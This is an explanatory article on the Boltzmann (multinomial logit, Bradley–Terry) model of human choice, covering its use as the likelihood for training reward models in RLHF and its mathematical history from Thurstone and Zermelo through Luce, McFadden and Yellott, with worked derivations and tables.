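# The Boltzmann (Multinomial Logit) Model of Human Choice as a Likelihood for Learning Rewards from Feedback

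## The model and the learning problem it serves

The Boltzmann model of human choice gives the probability that a person will pick a given option from a set. This probability is proportional to the exponential of the option's value to that person, so people pick options they value more often, but not always. Economists call the model the multinomial logit and apply it to choices such as how to travel to work. Statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. Developers of large language models ask people which of two answers is better and use the formula to convert those judgments into numerical scores for training. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026) treats choice models of this kind as the mathematical foundation of the procedure.

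*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of preference data from a dataset called PRISM. A user asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. The data record only this choice, but a developer needs to know how much the user values each answer. Training will involve weighing, for example, a small gain in accuracy against a large loss in courtesy, and scoring answers that nobody has ever compared.

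Inconsistency in people's choices makes it possible to learn how strongly they prefer one option to another. If people always took the option they valued most, their choices would reveal only a ranking, because a slight preference and a strong one would look the same. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (Strzalecki, 2025) reports that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, whether the trials are minutes or days apart. People go back and forth between two answers they value almost equally but seldom do so when the gap is wide, so the frequency of a choice carries information about the size of the gap.

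This last step is a strong assumption. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of people choosing between health insurance plans that differ in cost, provider network and covered services. They may waver because the plans are hard to compare, even when one is much better. But in the Boltzmann model, wavering always means that the values are close.

### The formula

The model starts with a set of options. According to Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard econometrics text, the options must be mutually exclusive, cover everything the person could do, and be finite in number. Asking a person to pick one of two answers meets all three requirements. Adding a third button marked "about the same" does not fit the two-option formula, which has no category for ties.

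Each option i has a latent utility u_i, an unobserved number that says how much the person values it. Models in this family then add a random disturbance, the noise, to each utility and suppose that the person picks whichever option has the highest total. Any model built this way is a random utility model. The Boltzmann model is the member of the family that results when the disturbances are independent draws from one particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel. Its choice probabilities are

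P(i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every option in the set. The operation on the right, which exponentiates a list of numbers and then divides by the total so that the results add up to one, is the softmax function. The remaining symbol, β, is the rationality parameter. It is the inverse of the noise scale, so a large β means little noise.

If three options have utilities 2, 1 and 0, then at β = 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives choice probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling β to 2 raises the best option's probability to 0.867.

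| β | Option with utility 2 | Option with utility 1 | Option with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

At zero the person ignores the utilities altogether. As β grows, the choice approaches certainty, though the worst option never quite reaches probability zero.

The name comes from physics. In the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics, the probability that a system is in a given state is proportional to the exponential of minus the state's energy divided by temperature. Replacing negative energy with utility and inverse temperature with β gives the choice rule. Psychologists derived the same rule differently, from an axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed. Researchers use the name "Boltzmann" mostly in robotics and AI. *LESS is More* (2020), for instance, uses "Boltzmann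 model" only for Luce's rule applied to trajectories, the sequences of actions a person or robot might take.

### What choices cannot fix

Add 100 to every utility in the example, so that the options are worth 102, 101 and 100. Every exponential grows by the same factor, exp(100β), which then cancels between numerator and denominator, and the probabilities stay exactly where they were. Only differences in utility matter. With two options A and B this is visible in the formula itself, which simplifies to

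P(A over B) = σ(β(u_A − u_B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The S-shaped curve σ is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and at β = 1 a gap of one gives 0.73.

The unit of utility is as arbitrary as its zero point. Doubling all the utilities and halving β again changes nothing observable. For language models, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise scale vary from prompt to prompt and points out that choices between two answers identify only the gap in reward divided by the noise scale. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish someone with weak preferences and little noise from someone with strong preferences and proportionally more noise. More generally, Train writes that utility "has no natural level or scale".

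Analysts deal with this by convention. They may fix the utility of one reference option, which sets the level. They usually set β to 1 to fix the scale, and Liu and colleagues omit it from their formula, which is equivalent. A score of 3.2 for an answer therefore means nothing on its own. The choices also give no basis for comparing scores across prompts, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt and any constant specific to that prompt cancels.

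If two people judge the same pairs and have the same utilities, however, the data can show that one of them is noisier and so has a lower β. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) lower β for individual comparisons that look biased. They describe the usual practice as using a single fixed β, which amounts to assuming that every annotator is equally reliable on every question.

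### From choices to estimates

The formula gives the probabilities of choices from known utilities, so learning has to work backward to infer utilities from observed choices. It does this using the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameters assigns to the choices people made. One computes the likelihood for different candidate utilities and prefers the candidates for which it is highest.

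Suppose a person faces the same two answers ten times and picks A seven times. Hold β at 1 and write d for the gap u_A − u_B. The probability of that sequence of choices is σ(d)^7 × (1 − σ(d))^3. This is 0.00098 when d = 0 and only 0.00070 when d = 2, because someone with that strong a preference would be expected to pick B less often. The probability peaks at 0.0022 when d ≈ 0.85, where σ(d) = 0.7, so 0.85 is the maximum likelihood estimate of d. With many comparisons, the likelihood is the product of the individual probabilities, and in practice people maximise its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The training loss for reward models is the negative of this log-likelihood.

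If the person had picked A all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising as d grew, and no finite estimate would be best. This problem is usual in language-model data, where a given pair of answers may be judged only once. The remedy is to estimate the utilities of different answers jointly. In the simplest version, shown by Liu and colleagues, an answer's utility is a weighted sum of features that a neural network extracts from the prompt and the answer. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, and a judgment on one pair shifts the estimates for every other pair with similar features. The drawback is that the estimates now depend on the features as well as on the people.

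The method also applies to feedback other than comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses one likelihood, proportional to exp(β × reward), for several kinds of feedback. When a person watching a robot can press an emergency stop, the options are the halted trajectory and the one the robot was following. Pressing the button counts as choosing the halted trajectory, and not pressing it counts as choosing the other. The option set differs between kinds of feedback, and someone has to decide what it was.

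### Where the model enters the training of language models

The model's main use today is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human judgments and then trains a policy to score well on it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response, and here the policy is the language model itself. Liu and colleagues describe the usual pipeline. Developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Annotators, who supply the labels, then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. The choice model links the annotators' judgments to these scores. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the average score minus a penalty, τ × KL(policy ‖ reference). The KL divergence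 measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model from the first step, and the KL weight τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to chase its scores would drift toward answers that exploit its mistakes. How much a mistake matters depends on τ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can move a great deal of probability from one response to the other. An error that looked minor in the reward model can then become a conspicuous habit of the language model. (Many papers write β for the KL weight, or for its inverse. It is a different quantity from the rationality parameter: developers choose the KL weight, whereas the rationality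 parameter is supposed to describe people.)

RLHF is no longer the only method used for this part of training. Zeng and colleagues explain that for mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the solution is right, which requires no model of human choice. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained largely this way. But a version trained only on such checks wrote poorly and mixed languages, and the developers returned to demonstrations and human preferences for the last stages of R1's training. Where no such program exists, as with tone or tact, the reward still has to come from someone's judgment. Horter and colleagues call the Boltzmann assumption the standard model for interpreting such judgments.

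### Three readings of the noise

The noise term could represent inconsistency in one person's choices, differences in preferences across a group, or the observer's ignorance. The algebra is the same in all three cases, which is convenient but also causes problems.

Most AI papers assume a person whose choices waver. The person's utilities are stable, but their attention and judgment sometimes fail. β is called the "rationality parameter" because it measures how reliably the person acts on what they value. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a variant in which the person settles for an option that is good enough. If all one knows is the average reward such a person will accept, then the distribution over choices that adds the fewest assumptions, the one with maximum entropy, is the Boltzmann distribution, and β falls as the person tolerates a larger shortfall in reward. In both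 versions, the noise is a departure from what the person would ideally choose, and a learner should try to infer what the person values despite the noise.

Economists often used choice probabilities to describe variation across a population. Daniel McFadden, who developed the multinomial logit for practical use, recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he derived the probabilities from a distribution of tastes across people, with each person switching from one alternative to another at his or her own tipping point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) formally defines the choice probability as the chance that an agent drawn at random from the population picks the option. Each agent may be perfectly consistent. The noise in this interpretation is the difference between individual tastes and the average, so a learner that filters it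 out discards information about people's preferences.

In Train's account, a choice "is fully determined" by its causes and appears random because the researcher observes only some of them. An annotator might prefer short answers because she is reading on a phone. Her choices will look unpredictable unless the researcher recorded the device. On this view β describes the dataset as much as the person, and recording more of the causes would raise it.

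Si illustrates why the difference matters with an example in which 60% of choices favour A over B. Everyone might pick A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people might always pick A and the rest always pick B. The Boltzmann formula gives a utility gap of 0.41 in both cases, but that gap describes individual people only in the first. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, but Si observes that researchers can rarely collect enough repeated choices from each person.

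With three options the confusion can become visible. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model utility gaps add, so odds multiply. The odds of choosing KitKat over Fruit Snacks should then be 5.25 × 1.38 ≈ 7.25, which means people should have chosen KitKat 88% of the time. Si shows that a population in which nobody wavers also fits the figures. If 39% of people rank Fruit Snacks first and the other 61% rank KitKat first, with suitable rankings below that, all three percentages come out right. The mismatch therefore doesn't have to mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. The pooled figures give no reason to think that the real subjects wavered, though they don't rule it out.

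Standard RLHF pools choices from many annotators. According to Halpern and colleagues, it treats the annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. It therefore handles disagreement between people as if it were one person's inconsistency. If annotators split 60 to 40 over whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one, this assumption implies that 40 percent of them made a mistake.

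## 1927–1977: How noisy utilities came to imply the softmax rule

The idea that inconsistent judgments are noise around a stable value comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In psychophysics experiments, people compared weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. Between 1927 and 1977, psychologists and economists worked out which kinds of noise lead to the softmax and how much of this they could test by observing people's choices.

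### Fluctuating impressions

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that an observer who compares the same two stimuli repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He inferred that each stimulus sets off an inner reaction, which he called a discriminal process, and that the strength of this reaction varies from one occasion to the next. When an observer compares two handwriting samples, the one that sets off the stronger reaction at that moment looks better.

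Each stimulus therefore has a typical value on a psychological scale and a spread around it, its "discriminal dispersion". In the vocabulary of later models the typical value is the latent utility and the fluctuation is the noise. Write u_1 and u_2 for the utilities of two stimuli, s_1 and s_2 for the standard deviations of their noise, and r for the correlation between the two fluctuations. If the noise is normal, the difference between the two reactions is normal as well, and

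P(1 over 2) = Φ( (u_1 − u_2) / √(s_1² + s_2² − 2r·s_1·s_2) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This is Thurstone's law, which he wrote the other way round, solved for the gap u_1 − u_2.

The full version has too many unknowns to be useful, because every pair of stimuli could have its own correlation. Thurstone described five cases, most of which add a simplifying assumption. In Case I, a single observer judges each pair many times, and the correlation r is the same for all pairs. With n stimuli, this leaves 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions, so an experimenter needs at least five stimuli. Case II replaces the single observer with a group in which each person judges each pair once. Thurstone thought this was safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. The same condition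 applies to a pool of annotators. Case III sets the correlation to zero, and Case IV assumes that the dispersions differ only a little.

Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal. Taking the common dispersion as the unit simplifies the law to u_1 − u_2 = 1.414z, where z is the normal score of the observed proportion. If 84.1% of judgments favour the first specimen, z is 1 and the specimens lie 1.41 dispersions apart. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse work and expected Case IV to be more useful. Yet the Boltzmann model descends from Case V and also gives every option the same amount of noise, so it cannot represent an answer whose quality is unusually hard to judge.

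Thurstone had no evidence that the reactions were normally distributed, so he defined the psychological scale as whatever spacing of the stimuli makes them so. This definition can still fail, because a spacing that makes the reactions to one stimulus normal must also make the reactions to its neighbours normal. He wrote that a rectangular distribution leads to gross discrepancies with experimental data. He suggested that others try different shapes, such as a triangular one, and thought that showing which shape fits best might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement.

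Later psychologists were more concerned about this. S. S. Stevens called the procedure "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, quoted that remark and replied that assuming normality has consequences an experimenter can check. Their main example is a task in which people sort stimuli into ordered categories. An experimenter can always stretch the scale until the judgments of one stimulus look normal, but cannot always do this for all the stimuli at once.

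Comparisons allow a similar check because normal scores add in Case V. If A beats B 84.1% of the time (z = 1) and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 97.7% of the time (z = 2). A large departure from that figure would count against the model, but small departures turned out to be hard to detect.

### Strength as a ratio

The logistic version of the pair rule came from chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others, so that a plain count of points was unfair. He gave each player a positive strength v and set

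P(r beats s) = v_r / (v_r + v_s).

In Zermelo's model, a player three times as strong as the opponent wins three games in four. Zermelo estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, which R. A. Fisher had only recently developed. As an example, he rated the players in the New York tournament of 1924, which Emanuel Lasker won. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the ratio formula, but his familiarity with statistical mechanics may have led him to maximum likelihood.

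Zermelo also ran into the problem of the person who picks A ten times out of ten, for whom no finite estimate is best. In a tournament, the same problem arises with a player who wins every game, or with any group of players who never lose to anyone outside it. Lester Ford later gave a condition that rules this out, which is that for every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in the second group must have beaten someone in the first. If the results meet this condition, the likelihood has a single peak once the arbitrary unit of strength is fixed.

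The paper had little influence at the time. Glickman dates it to 1928 and most other authors to 1929. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, write that statisticians noticed it only in the mid-1960s, though Glickman found one brief citation from 1955. By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same model independently, in 1952, and it took their names. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* credits them with a step that Zermelo had missed, which was to notice that the logarithms of the strengths lie on a linear scale. Setting v = exp(βu) and dividing the top and bottom of Zermelo's formula by v_r gives

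P(r beats s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_r − u_s))) = σ(β(u_r − u_s)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model in the form that reward modelling uses. Like Case V, it turns a gap in utility into a probability. The only difference is the link function, logistic here and normal in Thurstone's law.

### Luce's axiom

Thurstone, Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry were all concerned with pairs. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition that covers choices from sets of any size and mentions neither noise nor utility. Let T be the full set of options, S any part of it, and P_S(i) the probability that a person offered S picks i. Luce's choice axiom is

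P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ_{k in S} P_T(k).

Under the axiom, when some options are removed, the probabilities of the remaining ones grow in proportion to what they already were. The previous section's example had three options with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and choice probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Removing the worst option raises the best one's probability to 0.665 / 0.910 = 0.731. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same figure for a utility gap of one.

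The derivation of the scale is short, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set it out. Choose any positive constant κ and define v_i = κP_T(i). Put v_i / κ in place of P_T(i) everywhere in the axiom. The constant cancels, leaving

P_S(i) = v_i / Σ_{k in S} v_k

for every set S. So the axiom implies that choice probabilities are proportional to a fixed scale value. The converse is immediate, because probabilities of this form satisfy the axiom whatever the values are. The scale is unique up to multiplication by a constant. If no probability is zero, every v_i is positive and has a logarithm, so one can write v_i = exp(βu_i), and the Boltzmann formula appears.

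The exponential adds no assumption to this argument. Any positive number is the exponential of some number, so Luce's axiom can be written equally well with v or u. The exponential form becomes an assumption only when u has a meaning independent of the choices, for instance when a modeller defines utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features, or as the reward a robot collects along a path.

Dividing the formula for i by the formula for j shows that the odds P_S(i) / P_S(j) equal v_i / v_j in every set S that contains both. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Heckman's (2023) lecture notes, *Conditional Logit Models*, start from IIA and derive the choice probabilities. The probabilities in S must sum to one, so P_S(i) = 1 / Σ_{j in S} odds(j : i), and under IIA these odds are the same in every set. Anyone who knows the odds for every pair can therefore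 calculate the choice probabilities for every larger set.

People often narrow a choice in stages, first to a shortlist and then to a single option. Luce found the axiom plausible because he thought that, for simple decisions, the probability of choosing a given option should not depend on which shortlist they used. Hamilton and colleagues report that he expected this to fail for complex choices, where the intermediate categories would probably matter. Picking the best of several long answers to a medical question may not be a simple decision in his sense, unlike picking the loudest of several tones. Economists soon found that the axiom had a different problem with sets that contain near-duplicates.

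The classical results also assume that the researcher has observed every choice set, or at least every pair. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that real datasets typically contain neither, and work out what Luce's rule implies for an arbitrary collection of choice sets.

### Two curves that nearly coincide

By 1959 there were two rules for choices between two options, Thurstone's with the normal curve and Luce's with the logistic. The units of utility are arbitrary, so a fair comparison first rescales one curve to fit the other as closely as possible, which takes a factor of about 1.7. For example, the normal curve gives Φ(1) = 0.841 and the logistic gives σ(1.7) = 0.846.

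| Gap in utility, x | Normal curve, Φ(x) | Logistic curve, σ(1.7x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.701 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

The curves are never more than one percentage point apart. Luce printed a comparison of this kind in his 1959 book. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models also usually give very similar fits to experimental data.

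The additivity check does little to distinguish the two rules either. In the earlier example, A beat B 84.1% of the time and B beat C equally often, so Case V predicted that A would beat C 97.7% of the time. Under the logistic rule the odds multiply, from 5.30 to 1 for each step to 28.1 to 1 for both together, so the prediction is 96.6%. Even an experimenter who knew the first two percentages exactly would need between about 650 and 1,000 comparisons of A with C before the difference between the predictions amounted to two standard errors. Uncertainty about those percentages would raise the number.

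The curves do differ in the tails. At a gap of 3, the worse option wins about once in 740 comparisons under the normal rule and about once in 165 under the logistic. This affects estimation because the loss from a label that contradicts a large gap grows roughly with the square of the gap under the normal rule, but only in proportion to the gap under the logistic. At a gap of 5, the losses are 15.1 and 8.5. A careless label therefore adds less to the loss of a reward model with a logistic link, which is a practical advantage unrelated to psychology.

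### From Gumbel noise to the softmax

Luce's axiom makes no mention of noise, and Thurstone's law starts from it. The link between them is a particular noise distribution, with distribution function

F(x) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

This is the Gumbel distribution, with its scale set by β. Psychologists of the period called it the double exponential, and McFadden and Heckman call it the Weibull.

Suppose that option i has total utility u_i + ε_i, that the noise terms ε are independent draws from F, and that the person picks the option with the highest total. Fix the noise on option i at some value x. Option i then wins if, for every other option j, u_j + ε_j is less than u_i + x, that is, if ε_j is less than x + u_i − u_j. The probability of this for a single j is F(x + u_i − u_j). Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply. Averaging over x, with f for the density of the noise,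 gives

P(i) = ∫ f(x) · Π_{j≠i} F(x + u_i − u_j) dx,

where the integral runs over all real x. This much holds for any independent noise with a common distribution. With normal noise and three or more options the integral has no simple solution.

With Gumbel noise it does. The density, the derivative of F, is f(x) = β exp(−βx) · exp(−exp(−βx)), and each factor in the product is

F(x + u_i − u_j) = exp(−exp(−βx) · exp(β(u_j − u_i))).

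Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, and every exponent here contains the same term exp(−βx). The last factor of the density fits the pattern as well, as the case j = i. Everything therefore collects into

P(i) = ∫ β exp(−βx) · exp(−A·exp(−βx)) dx, with A = Σ_j exp(β(u_j − u_i)),

where the sum now includes i itself. Substitute t = exp(−βx). As x goes from minus infinity to infinity, t falls from infinity to zero, and dt = −β exp(−βx) dx. The integral becomes

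P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−At) dt = 1/A.

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/A by exp(βu_i) gives

P(i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j),

which is the softmax. For the best option in the running example, at β = 1, A = 1 + exp(−1) + exp(−2) = 1.503, and 1/A is the familiar 0.665.

The mathematical psychologists Holman and Marley found this result, and Luce and Patrick Suppes published it on their behalf in 1965. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) reproduces Holman and Marley's own proof, which makes it easier to see where the ratio comes from. If ε is Gumbel noise with β = 1, then exp(−ε) follows an exponential distribution, the standard model for the waiting time until a random event. Picking the option with the highest u_i + ε_i is the same as picking the one with the lowest exp(−ε_i) / v_i, where v_i = exp(u_i). This quantity is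 the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate v_i, so the chosen option is the one whose event happens first. The probability that event i happens first is its share of the total rate, v_i / Σ v_j, which is Luce's formula.

### The best option, the difference and the noise scale

The same algebra shows what happens to the winner. The highest total in a set is below x only if every total is below x, so

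P(max ≤ x) = Π_j exp(−exp(−β(x − u_j))) = exp(−exp(−βx) · Σ_j exp(βu_j)).

If we write m = (1/β) ln Σ_j exp(βu_j), the log-sum-exp of the utilities, the right-hand side becomes exp(−exp(−β(x − m))). This is a Gumbel distribution with the same spread, shifted to m. The expected value of the best total is therefore m + γ/β, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

In the example, m = ln 11.11 = 2.41 and the expected best total is 2.98. The best option by itself has an expected total of 2.58. The extra 0.41 comes from the occasions when noise gives one of the other two options a higher total.

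Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* uses this property to reach the softmax without a many-option integral. He treats the choice of i from a large set as a comparison between i and the best of the other options. The highest utility among those other options is a single Gumbel variable, so the two-option formula applies. Bierlaire warns that this step works only if all the noise terms have the same scale. It would fail for Thurstone's ambiguous specimen, which has a larger dispersion.

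The two-option formula also gives the distribution of the difference between two noise terms. Option A is chosen over B when ε_B − ε_A is less than u_A − u_B, and the softmax gives this a probability of σ(β(u_A − u_B)). Since this holds for any utility gap d, the probability that ε_B − ε_A is less than d is σ(βd), so the difference of two independent Gumbel variables is logistic. If choices are modeled as noisy utilities, this explains the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model.

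The Gumbel distribution also supports reading β as the inverse of the noise scale. Its variance is π²/(6β²), so its standard deviation is about 1.28/β.

### Whether other noise would do

In 1959 Luce asked which noise distributions would produce his rule, first for pairs and then for larger sets. Holman and Marley proved that Gumbel noise is sufficient, but the full answer took nearly twenty years.

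Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, proved that every model of Luce's form arises from some random utility model. According to McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, their proof showed that a suitable distribution exists without constructing one, and it did not require the noise terms to be independent. Without independence, the noise cannot be identified from choices because, as Yellott explains, adding the same random amount to every option never changes the ranking of the totals. Thurstone's example was an observer in a generous mood, who sees more merit in both handwriting samples at once, so the mood, however strong, does not affect the choice.

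The interesting case is therefore independent and identically distributed noise, where each option gets its own independent draw from one common distribution. For pairs, Adams and Messick had shown that such noise reproduces Luce's rule if and only if the difference of two draws is logistic. McFadden proved that for larger sets the noise must be Gumbel, a result that circulated from 1972 in his working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. His proof needed a technical restriction on the noise, and a proof that Yellott had presented in 1971 needed a different one. Yellott's 1977 paper removed both restrictions and determined when the noise must be Gumbel.

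He defined two noise distributions as equivalent for a kind of experiment if they allow exactly the same collections of choice probabilities, as the utilities range over all possible values. He proved that some non-Gumbel distributions are equivalent to Gumbel noise when the experiment offers only pairs, but that none are when it offers a set of three options as well as each pair from that set.

For pairs, the simplest alternative to Gumbel noise is its mirror image, the distribution of −ε. Reversing the sign of both noise terms reverses the sign of their difference, but the difference has a logistic distribution symmetric about zero, so its distribution doesn't change. Mirror-image noise therefore gives exactly the Bradley–Terry model. With three options, the same integral computed for −ε no longer gives the softmax rule. The table uses utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1.

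| Choice | Gumbel noise | Mirror-image Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Best over worst | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Middle over worst | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Best, from all three | 0.665 | 0.702 |
| Middle, from all three | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Worst, from all three | 0.090 | 0.053 |

Paired comparisons could not distinguish the two columns, however many were collected, but a few hundred choices from the full set could, because one in eleven people picks the worst option in the first column and one in nineteen does in the second. Mirror-image noise also violates Luce's axiom, because the odds of choosing the best option over the worst are 7.4 to 1 when only those two are available and 13 to 1 when the middle option is also present.

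Distributions other than the Gumbel and its mirror image can produce noise with logistic differences. Yellott drew on an example that the statistician R. G. Laha constructed in 1964, which has no obvious relation to the Gumbel. It is a legitimate distribution that paired comparisons cannot rule out, although its formula fills at least a page and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

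Pairs fall short and triples suffice because they provide different information about the noise. A distribution's characteristic function, φ(t), identifies it completely. This function is the average value of exp(itX), where X is a draw from the distribution and i is here the imaginary unit. The difference between two independent draws has the characteristic function φ(t)φ(−t) = |φ(t)|². This squared magnitude does not depend on the angle of the complex number φ(t), so noise distributions whose characteristic functions differ only in angle have identically distributed differences.

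Choices from three options depend on two differences, ε_2 − ε_1 and ε_3 − ε_1, whose joint characteristic function is φ(s)φ(t)φ(−s − t). Suppose that φ is never zero and that a second distribution, with characteristic function ψ, gives the same joint function. Let h = ψ/φ. Then h(s)h(t)h(−s − t) = 1 for all s and t. Setting s to zero shows that h(−t) = 1/h(t), so h(s)h(t) = h(s + t). The only ratios of characteristic functions that satisfy this equation are h(t) = exp(ibt) for some constant b. Multiplying φ by exp(ibt) shifts the noise by b for every option, which never affects a choice. The characteristic function of the Gumbel is never zero, so the argument applies, and Gumbel noise is unique up to location and scale.

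Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum or difference of two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal. Perfect pair data that followed Thurstone's curve exactly would therefore establish normal noise, whereas perfect pair data that followed the logistic curve would not establish Gumbel noise. Thurstone seems to have assumed in 1927 that confirming his law would confirm his distribution, and he was right. Yellott comments that if Thurstone had started with almost any other distribution, this assumption would have been either wrong or still unsettled.

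Real pair data are imperfect and may not distinguish between competing theories. Yellott describes a third theory, the threshold model that Richard Dawkins published in 1969 in a study of animal behaviour. Each option has a threshold, and the animal chooses at random among the options whose thresholds are below its fluctuating level of excitation. Dawkins reported a large body of paired choices, and all three models fitted them very well. Choices from three options separate Dawkins's model from the other two, because in his model the chance of picking the worst option does not depend on how good the middle one is. No model with independent, identically distributed noise of the kind Yellott studied can reproduce that.

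### Coffee, tea and milk

Only Gumbel noise yields Luce's axiom, but this does not explain why we should expect the noise to be Gumbel. Yellott looked for a weaker and more natural condition that would lead to Gumbel noise.

Suppose someone may take one drink from a tray holding a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. Now suppose the tray holds k identical cups of coffee, k identical cups of tea and k identical glasses of milk, and the person may still take only one drink. If all that matters is how much the person likes each drink, the probability of choosing coffee should be the same for every k. Yellott called this property invariance under uniform expansion of the choice set. Luce's axiom implies it, because multiplying each drink's total scale value by k leaves the ratios between them unchanged, but the property alone does not imply Luce's axiom.

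Suppose now that every single cup gets its own independent draw of noise. The person effectively compares the luckiest cup of coffee with the luckiest cup of tea and the luckiest glass of milk. The luckiest of k draws from F has the distribution function F(x)^k. Invariance then requires that noise with distribution F^k always lead to the same choices as noise with distribution F, and Yellott showed that this holds only if F^k is a shifted copy of F:

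F(x)^k = F(x + b_k) for every k.

Gumbel noise satisfies the tray condition because raising its distribution function, exp(−exp(−βx)), to the power k only shifts it to the right by (ln k)/β. All three drinks gain the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. Yellott proved that no other distribution satisfies the condition, so if the noise is independent and identically distributed, the condition implies Gumbel noise and therefore Luce's axiom.

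Normal noise fails because the largest of many normal draws varies less than a single draw. If coffee is better than tea by one standard deviation of the noise, a person offered one cup of each takes coffee 76% of the time. With a hundred cups of each, they take coffee about 95% of the time. The effect is even stronger if the noise cannot exceed some limit, and the person becomes certain to take the best drink as the number of cups grows.

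How convincing this is depends on whether each cup gets its own noise. If the noise comes from the person's appetite for coffee that morning, every cup of coffee shares it, and multiplying all the drinks equally would leave the choice probabilities unchanged under normal noise too. Yellott called the condition only fairly reasonable. It is still much weaker than requiring the probabilities to stay the same when someone adds only coffee.

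Yellott speculated that if Thurstone had reasoned along these lines, he would have arrived at Luce's axiom three decades early. But the distribution was almost unknown in 1927. It became prominent a year later, when Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett used the same functional equation to show that it is one of only three shapes that the maximum of many independent draws can approach.

In the 1977 paper, Yellott also conjectured that experiments with three options could distinguish any two noise distributions of different types, not only the Gumbel from other distributions. Yellott (1978) disproved this in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*. He gave two densities, one proportional to (sin πx / x)² · (1 + cos 10πx) and the other the same with a sine in place of the cosine, that lead to identical predictions for every experiment with three options. The argument above does not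 apply to them because their characteristic functions are zero over whole intervals. The Gumbel's characteristic function is never zero, so the result about Luce's axiom still holds.

### Consequences for pairwise labels

Most human feedback on language models consists of choices between two answers, and these theorems imply that no amount of such data can identify the distribution of the noise. A reward model that predicted every paired choice with perfectly calibrated probabilities would confirm the logistic link function, but the noise could still be Gumbel, mirror-image Gumbel or the distribution Laha constructed. In practice even the link function is in doubt, since the normal curve fits nearly as well.

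A developer who only wants to predict which of two answers people prefer can ignore the differences between these kinds of noise, because they all give the same probabilities for pairs. Pair data can still refute the model, for example if the odds of choosing snack A over snack C don't equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

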